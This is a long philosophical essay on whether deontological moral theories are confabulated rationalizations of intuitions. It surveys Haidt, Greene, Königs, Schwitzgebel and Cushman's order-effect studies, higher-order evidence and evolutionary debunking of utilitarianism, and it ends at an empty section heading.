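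The best-known evidence about moral judgments comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Mihailov's *Is Deontology a Moral Confabulation?* describes a study in which Haidt and two colleagues told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to make love. Julie is taking birth control pills, and Mark uses a condom. Most participants immediately judged this wrong and gave inbreeding or psychological harm as reasons. When the experimenter reminded them of the contraception and that nobody in the story suffers psychologically, they gave up their reasons but still judged it wrong, saying things like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

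Haidt concludes that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and look for reasons only afterwards, whatever moral theory they hold. Greene accepts this for deontologists but exempts consequentialists because he thinks they tend to reason their way to their conclusions, a claim that is poorly supported.

The participants may have had a good reason for their verdict. We can blame someone for driving home drunk even if he arrives safely, because he took a risk he had no right to take. Participants may have thought the same of Julie and Mark. If so, the danger of psychological harm was a good reason, and their mistake was to drop it when the experimenter told them that everything had turned out well.

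Mihailov argues that even if we take the results at face value, Haidt's participants are poor models for deontologists. People who confabulate give a plausible explanation and believe it, but these participants offered reasons that the scenario had already ruled out, and abandoned them as soon as someone pointed this out. Philosophers have defended the Doctrine of Double Effect for much longer and against much better objections.

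An experiment by Thalia Wheatley and Haidt, which Greene also discusses, comes closer to the evidence he needs. The researchers hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust when they read either the word "often" or the word "take", and to forget the suggestion. The participants then read about a student council representative who "often picks" discussion topics of broad interest, or "tries to take up" such topics. He has done nothing wrong, but many of the people who read their word rated his behavior as somewhat wrong. One of them remarked, "It just seems like he's up to something." This person had made up a reason for a feeling that came from the hypnotist. The experiment shows that people *can* confabulate moral reasons, but only two participants gave the representative a high rating for wrongness, and a vague suspicion is much less developed than a theory of rights.

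Mihailov also doubts that strong emotion is likely to cause confabulation. Nisbett and Wilson found that people usually know why they respond as they do when the cause is conspicuous and a plausible reason for the response, but go wrong when it is subtle and implausible, like the position of a pair of pantyhose. Horror at the thought of pushing a man to his death is conspicuous. Mihailov cites a 2006 study in which people could typically state the principle that it is worse to harm someone through physical contact, although they hesitated to endorse it.

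This is a fair criticism of many of Greene's examples, but people can notice a strong feeling without knowing what provoked it. A deontologist may know that pushing the man horrifies her and believe this is entirely because it uses him as a means, when it is also because it involves personal force. The 2006 study may even help Greene, because people who notice that physical contact affects them, and who do not think it should, have a motive to look for a more respectable reason.

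### Do philosophers rationalize too?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether people who assess arguments for a living are harder to mislead than the participants in these experiments. They gave pairs of moral scenarios in varying order to professional philosophers and two groups of non-philosophers. In the results Schwitzgebel (2015) summarizes, the order effect was no smaller among philosophers than among non-philosophers. When philosophers read a version of Push before a version of Standard, 73 percent rated the two acts the same on a seven-point scale, compared with 54 percent when they read Standard first. Expertise in ethics did not help either. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, gives figures of 75 and 50 percent for philosophers with a doctorate who specialized in ethics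 or considered themselves competent in it.

An unstable judgment isn't necessarily a rationalization. But at the end of the questionnaire, the researchers also asked whether, as a general principle, using one person's death as a means to saving several people is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. They counted "worse" as endorsing the Doctrine of Double Effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* that 62 percent of philosophers endorsed it if they had read Standard first, and 46 percent if they had read Push first. It seems that the order affected whether they saw a difference between the cases, and that some of them then chose a principle to match. Non-philosophers did not adjust their principles in this way, perhaps because they didn't see the connection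 between the principle and the cases.

The gap grew when the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of scenarios, about moral luck, such as one in which a drunk driver hits a tree and another in which he hits a girl. When both pairs were ordered to encourage people to see a difference, 70 percent of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of Double Effect, compared with 28 percent when both were ordered the other way. For the ethicists with doctorates, the figures were 62 and 29 percent. Everyone had read the same scenarios before answering, so it is hard to attribute these differences to some people having learned from a case that others had not seen.

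Jeremy Pierce, a reader of Schwitzgebel's blog, objected that, on some views, looking for the principle that best fits our judgments about cases is the right way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that a philosopher might find a true principle this way and defend it well, but he worries that the judgments, and the principles that follow them, depend heavily on things the philosopher would not accept as reasons. His reply is convincing. Fitting principles to judgments is acceptable in itself, but if the order of the questions decided the judgments, a principle that fits them has the same problem.

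A larger study, however, did not reproduce the finding about principles. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reported the answers of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read a version of Standard and either a version of Push or a version with a trapdoor. The researchers told half of them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made this half wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

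Order again affected judgments about the cases. Of everyone who read Standard and Push, 24 percent rated them the same when Standard came first and 45 percent when Push came first. With the trapdoor in place of Push, the figures were 46 and 70 percent. The researchers found no good evidence that the effect was smaller among philosophers, among people told to reflect, or among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion. But 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of Double Effect after reading Standard first, and 62 percent after reading it second. This difference was not statistically significant and went in the opposite direction from the one in 2012.

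Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that the other questions in the survey may have weakened the effect. Only 66 of the philosophers had answered under conditions close to the original ones without knowing of earlier research on philosophers and trolley problems, too few for a proper comparison. They did find that philosophers were more likely to say that it is worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way after reading Push (16 percent) than after reading about the trapdoor (10 percent). But Push may simply have led some philosophers to consider a point that the trapdoor did not bring to mind. Königs thinks deontologists are unlikely to escape the charge by denying that philosophers rationalize. That is true if the charge is only that philosophers sometimes do so, but the evidence that they choose *principles* to suit judgments with irrelevant causes is much less secure.

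The order-effect evidence also concerns philosophers in general, while Greene's argument concerns those who defend deontology. The philosopher Regina Rini, whose objections Schwitzgebel discusses, found it odd that order should affect philosophers who had known these cases for years and could just report what they had always thought. Singer, she says, would not need to work out his answer if you asked him about the drowning child. She suggested that the philosophers affected by order might have no settled view and might never rely on such intuitions in their work. In the 2015 study, philosophers who said their opinions were stable were affected as much as the others. Rini answered that people do not like to describe their professional opinions as unstable, and that researchers should test philosophers who use particular intuitions in their arguments and consider them reliable.

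Nobody seems to have carried out that test. Schwitzgebel and Cushman would not expect the order in which Thomson read Push and Standard to change her mind about whether they are equivalent. They also took a preliminary look at whether the order in which published papers on the trolley problem present the cases predicts the author's conclusion, and saw no strong relationship. In a reply to another reader, Schwitzgebel recalled a trend toward larger order effects among ethicists who favored consequentialism than among those who favored deontology or virtue ethics. If he recalled correctly, the order effects give no reason to single out deontologists.

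### Which theories match a gut reaction?

Königs argues that even if philosophers rationalize a good deal, the argument from confabulation applies to few deontological theories. He says we can plausibly call such a theory a confabulation only if it agrees with a gut reaction that a debunker has already shown to be unreliable.

Without the agreement, there is no coincidence to explain. If Alice had liked men of all heights, nobody would have suspected that height was behind her judgments. But deontologists disagree with one another, so their theories cannot all agree with the same reactions. Königs gives the example of distributive justice, where non-utilitarian philosophers have proposed many different answers to the question of how a society should share out its resources. Libertarians, who hold that the state may not take people's legitimate property just to make the distribution fairer,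 defend conclusions that many people find counterintuitive or even repugnant. Königs says that few people have libertarian gut reactions, so libertarian theory is unlikely to be a rationalization of such reactions.

This works against the suggestion that all deontologists are rationalizing what most people feel, but it is less effective against the suggestion that each deontologist is rationalizing what *she* feels. Alice could be rationalizing her devotion to very tall men even though most people do not share it. A libertarian may likewise have been indignant about taxes long before he had a theory of property. To find out, a debunker would have to study libertarians and learn what they felt before they became libertarians, since years of defending a theory can make its conclusions feel obvious.

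### Rationalizing a reliable intuition

The requirement that the gut reaction be unreliable is harder for a debunker to meet. Mihailov distinguishes two things that Greene means by "rationalization". One is confabulation, and the other is organizing one's intuitive responses and looking for the pattern in them. Mihailov points out that if the intuitions are reliable, there is nothing inherently wrong with the second, because the pattern will consist of features that really matter, though someone might still do it badly.

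Suppose instead that the best predictor of Alice's verdicts had been how much each man made her laugh. She decides by how she feels at the end of the evening. As in the original story, she gives her reasons only afterwards, telling you that one man was witty and another was dull. But her laughter was a good sign of wit, so her explanation is probably correct. Learning that she decides by feeling is therefore not enough to discredit her reasons. We also need to know whether the feeling responds to the qualities she mentions.

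Mihailov finds another gap in the original story. Height predicts Alice's choices, but wit may also influence them, since she may care about both and be aware of only one. To show that her talk of wit is *mere* rationalization, we would need evidence that wit made no significant difference. The same is true of deontologists. Many people object to the trapdoor as well as to Push, so a philosopher who says both acts are wrong because they use a man merely as a means may be citing something that really influences her.

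Greene's other examples meet the requirement even less well. He suggests that theories about our duties to distant strangers rationalize our stronger feelings for a child nearby, but distance alone does not seem to affect people's sense of obligation. And as Königs observes, Greene and Singer have not shown anything wrong with people's intuitions about distributive justice. If these intuitions are sound, a theory that makes sense of them could be sound too.

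Retributivism is a better example for the debunker, because it clearly agrees with a common feeling and Greene can explain why people would have that feeling even where punishment does no good. But his explanation is evolutionary. A desire to punish that spread because it was useful might, like the aversion to shoving, still be a fairly good guide, since what provokes it is usually wrongdoing. To discredit retributivism, Greene would have to show that the desire misleads people specifically when punishment has no benefits. Retributivists deny this, and Greene cannot assume it without siding with the utilitarian.

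Mihailov thinks evidence of confabulation can even count in favor of deontology. A superior knit is a good reason to choose one pair of pantyhose over another, so it sounded plausible as an explanation. The participants went wrong only in applying it to identical pairs. Similarly, inbreeding is a serious reason against incest in most cases, though not when there is no chance of a child. Mihailov reasons that if deontologists' confabulated explanations sound plausible, this is probably because duties and rights are good reasons in general.

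Mihailov is right that confabulating a reason in one case does not make it a bad reason everywhere. His positive conclusion is less convincing. A made-up explanation has to sound plausible to the people who hear it, and in a community that believes in astrology, an appeal to the stars would sound plausible. Mihailov acknowledges that whole communities can share mistaken norms, but says that a critic would need separate evidence of this. That seems fair, but defenders of rights need separate evidence too, because we can't tell whether there are any rights just from the fact that people find talk of them persuasive.

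Leben, in *When Psychology Undermines [Moral and Religious] Beliefs*, combines the attack on intuitions and the attack on arguments in a single test. He argues that psychology can undermine a belief when four conditions hold:

1. The belief has an intuition as its evidence.
2. A psychological mechanism can explain the intuition.
3. That mechanism is unreliable for forming beliefs of this kind.
4. Any other evidence for the belief depends on rationalization.

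Someone who believes in retribution only because it feels right satisfies condition 4, since she has no other evidence. If Greene could establish condition 3, he would undermine her belief without saying anything about philosophers. But a retributivist who also accepts Nozick's argument does have other evidence, and Greene has to show that this evidence depends on rationalization. General facts about how often people rationalize only weakly support a claim about one argument.

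We may learn more from the text of the argument. Nozick says that correct values must have some effect on a wrongdoer's life, but making him suffer is only one way to do this. Other people could persuade him to change, or make him compensate his victim. If Nozick had no good reason for choosing suffering, we might suspect that he wanted that conclusion from the start. But we would have found this gap in his argument by reading it, and it would be there whatever his motives were.

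## Is an argument against theorists weaker than an argument against intuitions?

If we can find the gap in Nozick's argument just by reading it, it is not obvious what the charge of rationalization adds. In work from 2018 included in *Problems for Moral Debunkers*, Königs argues that the charge has no place in academic debate, even if it is probably true. He does not extend this complaint to debunking arguments against intuitions, because those arguments remove support for deontology in a different way.

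### Losing evidence and misjudging it

Suppose that Clara, a deontologist, is certain that it is wrong to push in Push and then learns how much personal force affects such judgments. Her discovery is an ordinary undercutting defeater, so she now has less reason to trust her feeling. As Königs points out, this does not imply that she was wrong to count the feeling as evidence before she learned where it came from. She was no more unreasonable than someone who relies on a thermometer before learning that it is stuck.

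Now suppose Clara also has an elaborate argument against pushing, and Greene persuades her that she probably made it up to justify her feeling. This is higher-order evidence, because it concerns how well she weighed her reasons rather than rights or duties. Her reasons haven't changed since yesterday, so if they don't support her conclusion today, they didn't support it then either, and she should have noticed. Königs takes this point from the epistemologists David Christensen, who writes that such evidence "indicates that my former beliefs were rationally sub-par", and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who describes it as evidence that a belief was never justified.

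But evidence of bad reasoning can be misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* discusses a pilot, Aisha, whose evidence strongly supports her belief that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then realizes that she may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. Some philosophers say that she should lose confidence, since it would be reckless to head out over the Pacific. Others say that she should not, because the state of her brain doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank.

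According to Conee's *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, Lasonen-Aarnio herself argues that higher-order evidence has a limited capacity to defeat justification, though Conee thinks one of her supporting arguments relies on an unjustifiable assumption. Greene and Singer need to take a side on this, because they hold that an argument stops counting as evidence once we learn that its author probably confabulated it. Clara could reply that a good argument supports its conclusion however she arrived at it. That seems right, but it does not entitle her to be confident that her argument is good, just as Aisha's correct calculation does not entitle her to take off.

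### What a rationalizer's argument is worth

Accusing someone of rationalizing is more serious than telling her that she trusted a faulty feeling. But it may do less damage to her theory, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a philosopher writes an argument for retribution, which you have not read. From your experience of such arguments, you give it a 0.3 chance of being sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. An unbiased author would have a 0.9 chance of publishing it if it was sound, but only a 0.2 chance if it was unsound, because she would probably notice. The chance that it is sound and she publishes it is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that it is unsound and she publishes it is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. When you hear that she has published it, the chance that it is sound therefore rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66.

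A rationalizer wants the conclusion and overlooks any mistake that would undermine it, so the chance that he publishes the argument is 0.9 whether or not it is sound. If he publishes it, the chance that it is sound is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63) = 0.3, the same as before. His decision to publish is therefore not evidence for or against the argument, and people who rationalize sometimes hit on good arguments.

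You will seldom know for certain whether an author is unbiased or a rationalizer. If the two are equally likely, the chance that the published argument is sound is about 0.41. If there is only a one in five chance that the author is a rationalizer, the chance that the argument is sound is about 0.53.

Then you read the argument. Suppose you find no fault with 95 percent of sound arguments and miss the fault in 10 percent of unsound ones, whoever wrote them. With a more thorough check, of the kind possible for a short proof, you might miss the fault in only one unsound argument in a thousand.

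| What you know | Chance that an unbiased author's argument is sound | Chance that a rationalizer's argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The author published it | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| You read it and found no fault | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| You checked it thoroughly and found no fault | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| You found a fatal mistake | 0 | 0 |

An argument against theorists is usually weaker than an argument against intuitions, mainly because readers can check a theorist's reasoning for themselves. The author's bias matters a great deal to someone who has not read the argument, but it matters less the better a reader checks it. If Clara's only reason to think it wrong to push is that it seems wrong, and she learns that it would have seemed wrong to her either way, her intuition has no steps that she could check in the same way.

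The charge of rationalization is most effective against someone who relies on the authority of other philosophers. A student may reason that deontology must have some merit because so many clever people have defended it. If two unbiased philosophers independently endorsed the argument in the example, with the same chances as before, the chance that it was sound would rise to about 0.90, but endorsements from any number of rationalizers would leave it at 0.3.

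Greene's own conclusion is stronger than this. In a passage that Königs quotes, he calls it "exceedingly unlikely" that any coherent moral theory can accommodate our moral intuitions. To get such a low probability, he has to start with one well below 0.3, and the evidence that deontologists rationalize does not justify that starting point. His earlier attack on the intuitions would have to justify it. If he challenged only a few intuitions there, the charge of rationalization cannot make up for those he left out.

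### Why Königs would keep such arguments out of journals

Königs calls the charge of rationalization a polite way of saying that deontologists are probably bad thinkers. He thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the charge as an ad hominem fallacy. Following Harvey Siegel and John Biro, he holds that some facts about a person show that her advocacy of a claim is no reason to believe it. The critic goes wrong only if he infers from such facts that the claim is false, which Greene and Singer do not do.

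What Königs objects to is the imprecision. A critic who says only that an argument is probably a rationalization leaves us wondering whether it might be sound after all. He compares this with five other ways of dismissing someone's work:

- An argument is probably flawed because its author is a graduate student from a mediocre university.
- An argument is probably flawed because its author has always been badly wrong about such things.
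- A solution to the mind-body problem is probably flawed because people are bad at solving problems of that kind.
- Greene and Singer's case against deontology is probably flawed because it is easy to make mistakes when combining philosophy, neuroscience, psychology and evolutionary theory.
- An empirical study is probably flawed because its authors had ideological reasons for wanting the result.

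These inferences need not be fallacious, but the student may still insist that her critic show her the mistake, and so may Greene and Singer. Königs thinks scholars owe one another that explanation. He quotes Christopher Johnson, who says it can be sensible to judge the people who considered the facts when we lack the time or ability to consider the facts ourselves. But academic philosophers have no deadline for settling the dispute over deontology, and they conduct it as if patient work could settle it, so Königs sees no excuse for a shortcut that gives only a rough answer.

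Königs thinks this also explains why so many analytic philosophers distrust debunking. When Searle complained about critics who call a theory sexist or racist instead of answering it, he accused them of the genetic fallacy. Königs thinks Searle should have accused them of being vague about where the theory goes wrong.

Critics often leave it unclear which kind of debunking they have in mind. Someone who says that support for redistribution comes from envy may mean that envy makes inequality seem unfair, which would undercut an intuition. Or they may mean that envy makes people accept bad arguments for redistribution, which would be higher-order evidence. Königs asks debunkers to say which they mean, since he objects only to arguments that rely on higher-order evidence.

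Königs allows several uses of higher-order evidence. People may rely on it privately, since nobody has time to work through every philosophical dispute. They may also use it when they have to decide quickly. If a trolley were approaching and a group had a few minutes to choose, someone could fairly point out that the deontologists among them were probably rationalizing. The same goes for an expert panel advising on an urgent public question.

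A researcher may also use the suspicion of bias to choose a project. If deontologists probably rationalize, their arguments probably contain mistakes, so she has reason to look for them. Once she has found the mistakes, she may suggest why so many people missed them. For example, when Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski defend markets in things like sex and human organs, they first answer the arguments against them, and only then suggest that their opponents are rationalizing disgust. Königs thinks Greene and Singer should have done the same.

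### Is the ban too strict?

Scholars sometimes discount research without identifying a flaw in it, contrary to what Königs's example of the biased study suggests. When researchers combined the experiments on distraction and time pressure in trolley cases, they corrected for the likelihood that journals had favored small studies with positive results. They did not have to show which small studies were wrong, or why. The correction is acceptable because it uses data from the studies themselves and estimates how far the average is likely to be off.

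Scholars therefore already accept some higher-order evidence in print, if it is good enough. Greene's evidence is much weaker, because nobody has estimated what share of deontological arguments are rationalizations, or how much more often these are unsound than other arguments. Königs is right to resist Greene's charge, but a general ban on higher-order evidence would also exclude a careful survey that provided those estimates.

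Königs's reason for the ban depends on whether philosophers can settle their disputes by examining the arguments, and he acknowledges that they may not be able to. Some philosophical disagreements have lasted for centuries, and he concedes that someone might lose hope of resolving them in the usual way and prefer a rough estimate to no answer at all. He does not argue against that response. He claims only that if scholars have enough time and skill to assess the arguments, they should not take shortcuts, and that most academics believe they have enough of both.

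A long disagreement is some evidence that philosophers lack the skill, but it counts against Greene and Singer's project as much as against Kantian ethics. To justify a shortcut that favors utilitarians, a debunker would need evidence that deontologists reason worse than utilitarians do. The length of the dispute is not evidence of that, and is a better reason for everyone to be less confident.

The possibility that readers share the author's bias is a more serious problem for Königs. In the example, reading the argument helped because you were far more likely to approve of it if it was sound. Suppose instead that you find pushing as horrifying as the author does, and that you would approve of 95 percent of clever arguments against it, sound or not. Then your approval is no better evidence than the author's, and the chance that the argument is sound stays at 0.3 after you read it. Königs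 says that a deontologist accused of rationalizing may answer, "now show me where my argument has gone wrong." But a reader may miss the mistake for the same reason the author did.

This worry applies more to some parts of an argument than to others. Readers with any view of punishment can see the gap in Nozick's argument. His premise that correct values *must* have some effect in a wrongdoer's life is harder to assess. A reader who wants wrongdoers to suffer may find it plausible for that reason alone, and may have no way to judge it except by how plausible it seems. She is then relying on an intuition, and a debunker who could show that the intuition was unreliable would also undercut the argument.

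### Who can tell who is biased?

If readers may share a bias, it would help to know which of them do. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) examines how people decide that someone who disagrees with them is biased. In one of its examples, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had long, patient discussions about politics with Nozick, but they never agreed. Putnam concluded that a "complex of emotions and judgments" was keeping Nozick from a certain kind of sensitivity. Putnam may have been right, but Nozick could have said the same of him.

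Ballantyne rejects the simplest way of concluding that an opponent is biased, which is to reason that you are right, so she is wrong, and since she is clever and well informed, she must be biased. Anyone could dismiss any opponent this way. It is better to identify something that usually biases people and show that it applies to her. In an example Ballantyne takes from Christensen, a man at a school music contest says that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances. Ballantyne adds that you should also consider whether anything offsets the bias, since the father might be a professional contest judge trained to avoid favoritism.

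An accusation of rationalization should meet the same standard. Greene names a biasing factor, the emotional reaction to cases such as Push, and does not just assume that deontologists are wrong. Philosophical training is the natural candidate for an offsetting factor. The experiments on order effects suggest that training gives philosophers little protection when they judge cases, but those experiments did not test whether it helps them assess arguments.

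Ballantyne doubts that people are good at judging who is biased. Psychologists have found a "bias blind spot", a tendency to see much more bias in others than in oneself. People check themselves for bias by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal it, but judge others by their behavior. The difference tends to persist even when researchers give people detailed reports of what the others were thinking. People also tend to assume that they see things as they are, so anyone who disagrees must be misinformed or biased. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to him than students who agreed with it.

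Ballantyne treats these findings as higher-order evidence against our own confident judgments about who is biased. A pilot who suspects she has hypoxia should rely on an oxygen detector or some other independent check, not on the feeling that her thoughts are clear. Similarly, a utilitarian who feels sure that he is reasoning while deontologists are rationalizing should give that feeling little weight, and so should a deontologist who feels sure of the reverse. Trying harder to be fair may not help. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's own first judgment, but people who do this sometimes become more convinced that they were right.

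Ballantyne is concerned with whether to trust what opponents *say*, not with whether their arguments are sound, so his doubts do not stop anyone from examining an argument. But they make it harder to justify skipping that examination on the grounds that the author is biased. He suggests that thinkers might learn from editors and deans, who step aside when they have a conflict of interest, though he is unsure how this would work for beliefs. Philosophers could try a partial version by asking people to rate an argument's premises before revealing its conclusion. A reader who does not yet know that a premise will be used to support retribution has less reason to favor it.

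### When do people think an explanation debunks a belief?

Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, report five experiments on how people react to explanations of where beliefs come from. In the first, 173 people read about Michael, who learns that a region of his brain was active when he expressed a belief. The belief could be religious, scientific or moral, for example that killing an innocent person is wrong. Some participants read that activity in this region usually accompanies true beliefs, and others that it usually accompanies false ones. A third group read only that it accompanies beliefs about the same subject. All participants then said how the discovery should affect Michael's confidence in the belief.

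Participants thought Michael should become more confident if the region was associated with true beliefs and less confident if it was associated with false ones. This is sensible, although Berker would want to know what connects Michael's belief with the false ones before giving it up. But participants who read nothing about the region's reliability also thought the discovery should make Michael *more* confident. The later experiments suggest why. People took an explanation to support a belief when it described a mechanism working normally, but not when it described one working abnormally. They cared whether the mechanism was doing what it had evolved to do, not whether it was common.

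Greene and Singer think we should distrust the aversion to pushing because it is doing just what it evolved to do. If the participants are typical, many people would find the same explanation reassuring. But that explanation alone doesn't justify trusting the aversion, since a mechanism can work exactly as it evolved to and still mislead us, as the tendency to mistake boulders for bears does.

The last experiment supports Ballantyne's worry about fairness. People were more skeptical of explanations that traced a belief to abnormal functioning when they held the belief, and less skeptical when they opposed it. Deontologists and utilitarians may therefore disagree about whether a debunking explanation is credible before they consider what follows from it. This is another reason not to substitute the explanation for an examination of the theory.

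### Is there a neutral place to stand?

Amia Srinivasan (2019, *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*) doubts that debunkers can avoid taking sides. She imagines a critic who tells her that she is a feminist only because of her left-wing education, and that with a different education she would have believed something else. She would reply that she does not simply believe what her teachers taught her, but reflects on the experiences of women with the help of feminist theory. The critic will object that she is assuming the truth of feminism when she calls this a better method. Srinivasan thinks that neither she nor the critic can describe her method without taking a side in the dispute.

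Greene and Kamm could easily reach the same deadlock. She might say that what he calls rationalizing a feeling is working out what people's rights require. If they could choose between these descriptions only by relying on their moral views, Greene would have to assume that deontology was unsupported to accuse her of rationalizing.

But evidence can sometimes settle the question. To find out whether Alice really prefers wit to height, we could introduce her to a very funny short man and a very tall man who isn't funny. Similarly, a researcher could look for cases where a deontologist's principles conflict with her feelings, and see which she follows. Kant followed his principles when he condemned lying to the murderer. A single case cannot show how he usually reasoned, but it is the right sort of evidence, and a researcher could collect it without first deciding whether lying is wrong.

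In *The Archimedean Urge*, Srinivasan (2015) makes a further objection to critics who reject philosophical judgments because those judgments depend on culture or education. To conclude that a judgment is unjustified, these critics need a principle about what knowledge or justification requires. Philosophers dispute all the plausible candidates, and belief in them presumably depends on culture and education too. She cites evidence that Westerners are more likely than South Asians to accept the traditional skeptical argument that you might be a brain in a vat. A critic who distrusts every judgment with such a history should therefore distrust his own principle. His conclusion could still be true, but by his own standards he could not offer anyone a reason to accept it.

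Greene's argument does not defeat itself in this way, because he does not have to distrust every judgment with a contingent history. Alice's friends can recognize her explanations as rationalizations without a theory of knowledge. But Greene needs the principle that an argument stops counting as evidence when its author probably confabulated it, and Aisha's case shows that such principles are controversial. If philosophers readily rationalize, he also has some reason to wonder why this principle appeals to him.

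### Is it wrong to tell people that they are rationalizing?

Smyth (2021), in *A moral critique of psychological debunking*, raises a moral objection. He imagines advising a friend to seem mild and unambitious at work. Someone overhears and accuses him of wanting the same jobs as his friend and fearing that she will get them. The accusation may be true, and it is not fallacious, since it does not imply that the advice is bad. But Smyth thinks it humiliates him by presenting him as selfish and as someone whose moral advice people should not trust.

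Rini instead thinks such remarks hurt because moral demands feel as if we have to obey them, and it is hard to hold on to that feeling while thinking about the accidents that caused it. Smyth replies that a causal explanation can also be a compliment, and that these remarks hurt because they suggest a discreditable cause. If the bystander had said that the advice came from genuine care and long experience, the adviser would have been pleased.

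Smyth does not conclude that debunking people is always wrong. He sets four conditions:

1. The debunker is reasonably sure of the causes he alleges and of his evaluation of them.
2. His aim is good enough to justify undermining someone.
3. Debunking is an effective way to achieve that aim.
4. The benefits are worth any harm it does along the way.

He exempts philosophical debunking arguments because he thinks they are impersonal and usually concern positions. That is clearly right for an argument against the intuition about Push, which most people share. It is less clear for the charge that deontologists rationalize. That charge presents them as unreliable about morality, which Smyth thinks is painful in itself, even if it doesn't accuse them of selfishness. And Greene's examples include work by living philosophers such as Kamm.

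Smyth's conditions are therefore worth applying here, though he doesn't apply them to philosophy himself. The first is the hardest for Greene to meet. He has some evidence that people in general rationalize and that philosophers can be influenced by irrelevant factors, but very little evidence of why any particular philosopher accepts her theory.

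## Can utilitarianism be debunked in the same way as deontology?

The beliefs that support utilitarianism have causes too. If the origins of deontological beliefs discredit them, the origins of utilitarian beliefs may discredit those as well. Königs calls the risk that a debunking argument will undermine views its author wants to keep the backfiring problem.

Besides counting everyone's well-being equally, a utilitarian needs a view of what well-being is, for example that pleasure is good and suffering is bad. On Greene's view, as Caviola and Greene describe it, utilitarianism comes from reflective reasoning combined with a few very general premises, one of which is that suffering is bad. Reasoning can show which of two acts would cause less suffering, but the belief that suffering matters is an intuition, like many deontologists' belief that we may not use people merely as means.

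### Universal benevolence and egoism

*The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) is the most ambitious attempt to show that utilitarianism survives debunking where its rivals do not. It starts from a problem that the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick could not solve. Sidgwick found two principles equally rational: rational egoism, on which each of us has reason to promote only our own good, and universal benevolence, on which one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. The two often conflict, and he despaired of finding a rational way to choose between them.

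De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that evolution breaks the tie. In outline, they argue:

1. An intuition is unreliable if we can plausibly explain it by evolution or some other process that does not track the truth.
2. Evolution plausibly explains why people favor themselves and their relatives, because ancestors who did so left more descendants.
3. Evolution does not plausibly explain belief in universal benevolence, because people who act on it sometimes sacrifice their own vital interests for strangers.
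4. Evolution did give humans a general ability to reason, which was useful to them. That ability lets us grasp universal benevolence, just as it lets us grasp mathematical truths.
5. So belief in universal benevolence survives, while egoism and partiality lose their intuitive support.

Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, points out that this would help utilitarians considerably. For example, the complaint that their theory demands too much relies on the belief that we have special duties to our relatives. If that belief is unjustified, so is the complaint.

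Roger Crisp objects that evolution does not favor egoism either. When asked whether he would die to save his brother, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly said he would not, but that he would die for two brothers or eight cousins. Full siblings share on average half their genes and first cousins an eighth, so saving that many would preserve as many copies of his genes, on average, as his death would lose. An egoist who did not care about his cousins would not die for any number of them. Natural selection should therefore produce something between egoism and universal benevolence, a concern for one's family with some bias toward oneself.

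Replying to critics in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) concede this but deny that the two principles are equally far from what evolution would favor. They rightly point out that looking after yourself usually helps you reproduce, while sacrificing your own interests to help strangers usually does the opposite. But this compares the effects of acting on each principle, and a debunker needs to know what led people to believe it. Crisp suggests that universal benevolence extends an evolved concern for others, just as egoism extends an evolved concern for oneself. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that we would not expect evolution to produce any concern for people outside the small groups in which our ancestors lived. That may be true, but a belief can develop from an evolved attitude even if the belief itself never helped anyone reproduce.

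Brad Hooker offers a counterexample from everyday morality. Other things being equal, we should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small one to a young, fertile relative. Evolution does not obviously explain this belief. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that it follows from universal benevolence, so it supports their case. If Hooker changed the example so that we should favor the old relative over a stranger who would gain even more, they would debunk that belief by saying that we learn morality from our elders, most of whom are parents, and that it would suit them if we favored our families. This explanation is a little too convenient, because it would also suit parents if strangers were kind to their children, so the same sort of speculation could explain belief in benevolence.

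Step 4 is also weak. Crisp, like Berker, points out that mathematical ability has an evolutionary basis too. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that an ability to do arithmetic would not have helped our ancestors survive unless it tracked the truth, whereas having true moral beliefs gave no such advantage. This reply protects their case against egoism but somewhat weakens their case for benevolence. If moral truth made no difference to survival, natural selection never corrected our reasoning about morality, and the success of our reasoning in arithmetic is little evidence of its reliability in ethics.

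*The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* also cites thinkers in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu traditions who seem to have converged on something like universal benevolence. Crisp (2025), in a later paper with the same title, replies that beneficence in these traditions depends on roles and reciprocity and is far from the utilitarian principle. An egoist could equally cite the same thinkers' view that some self-love is reasonable.

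### Prudence and benevolence

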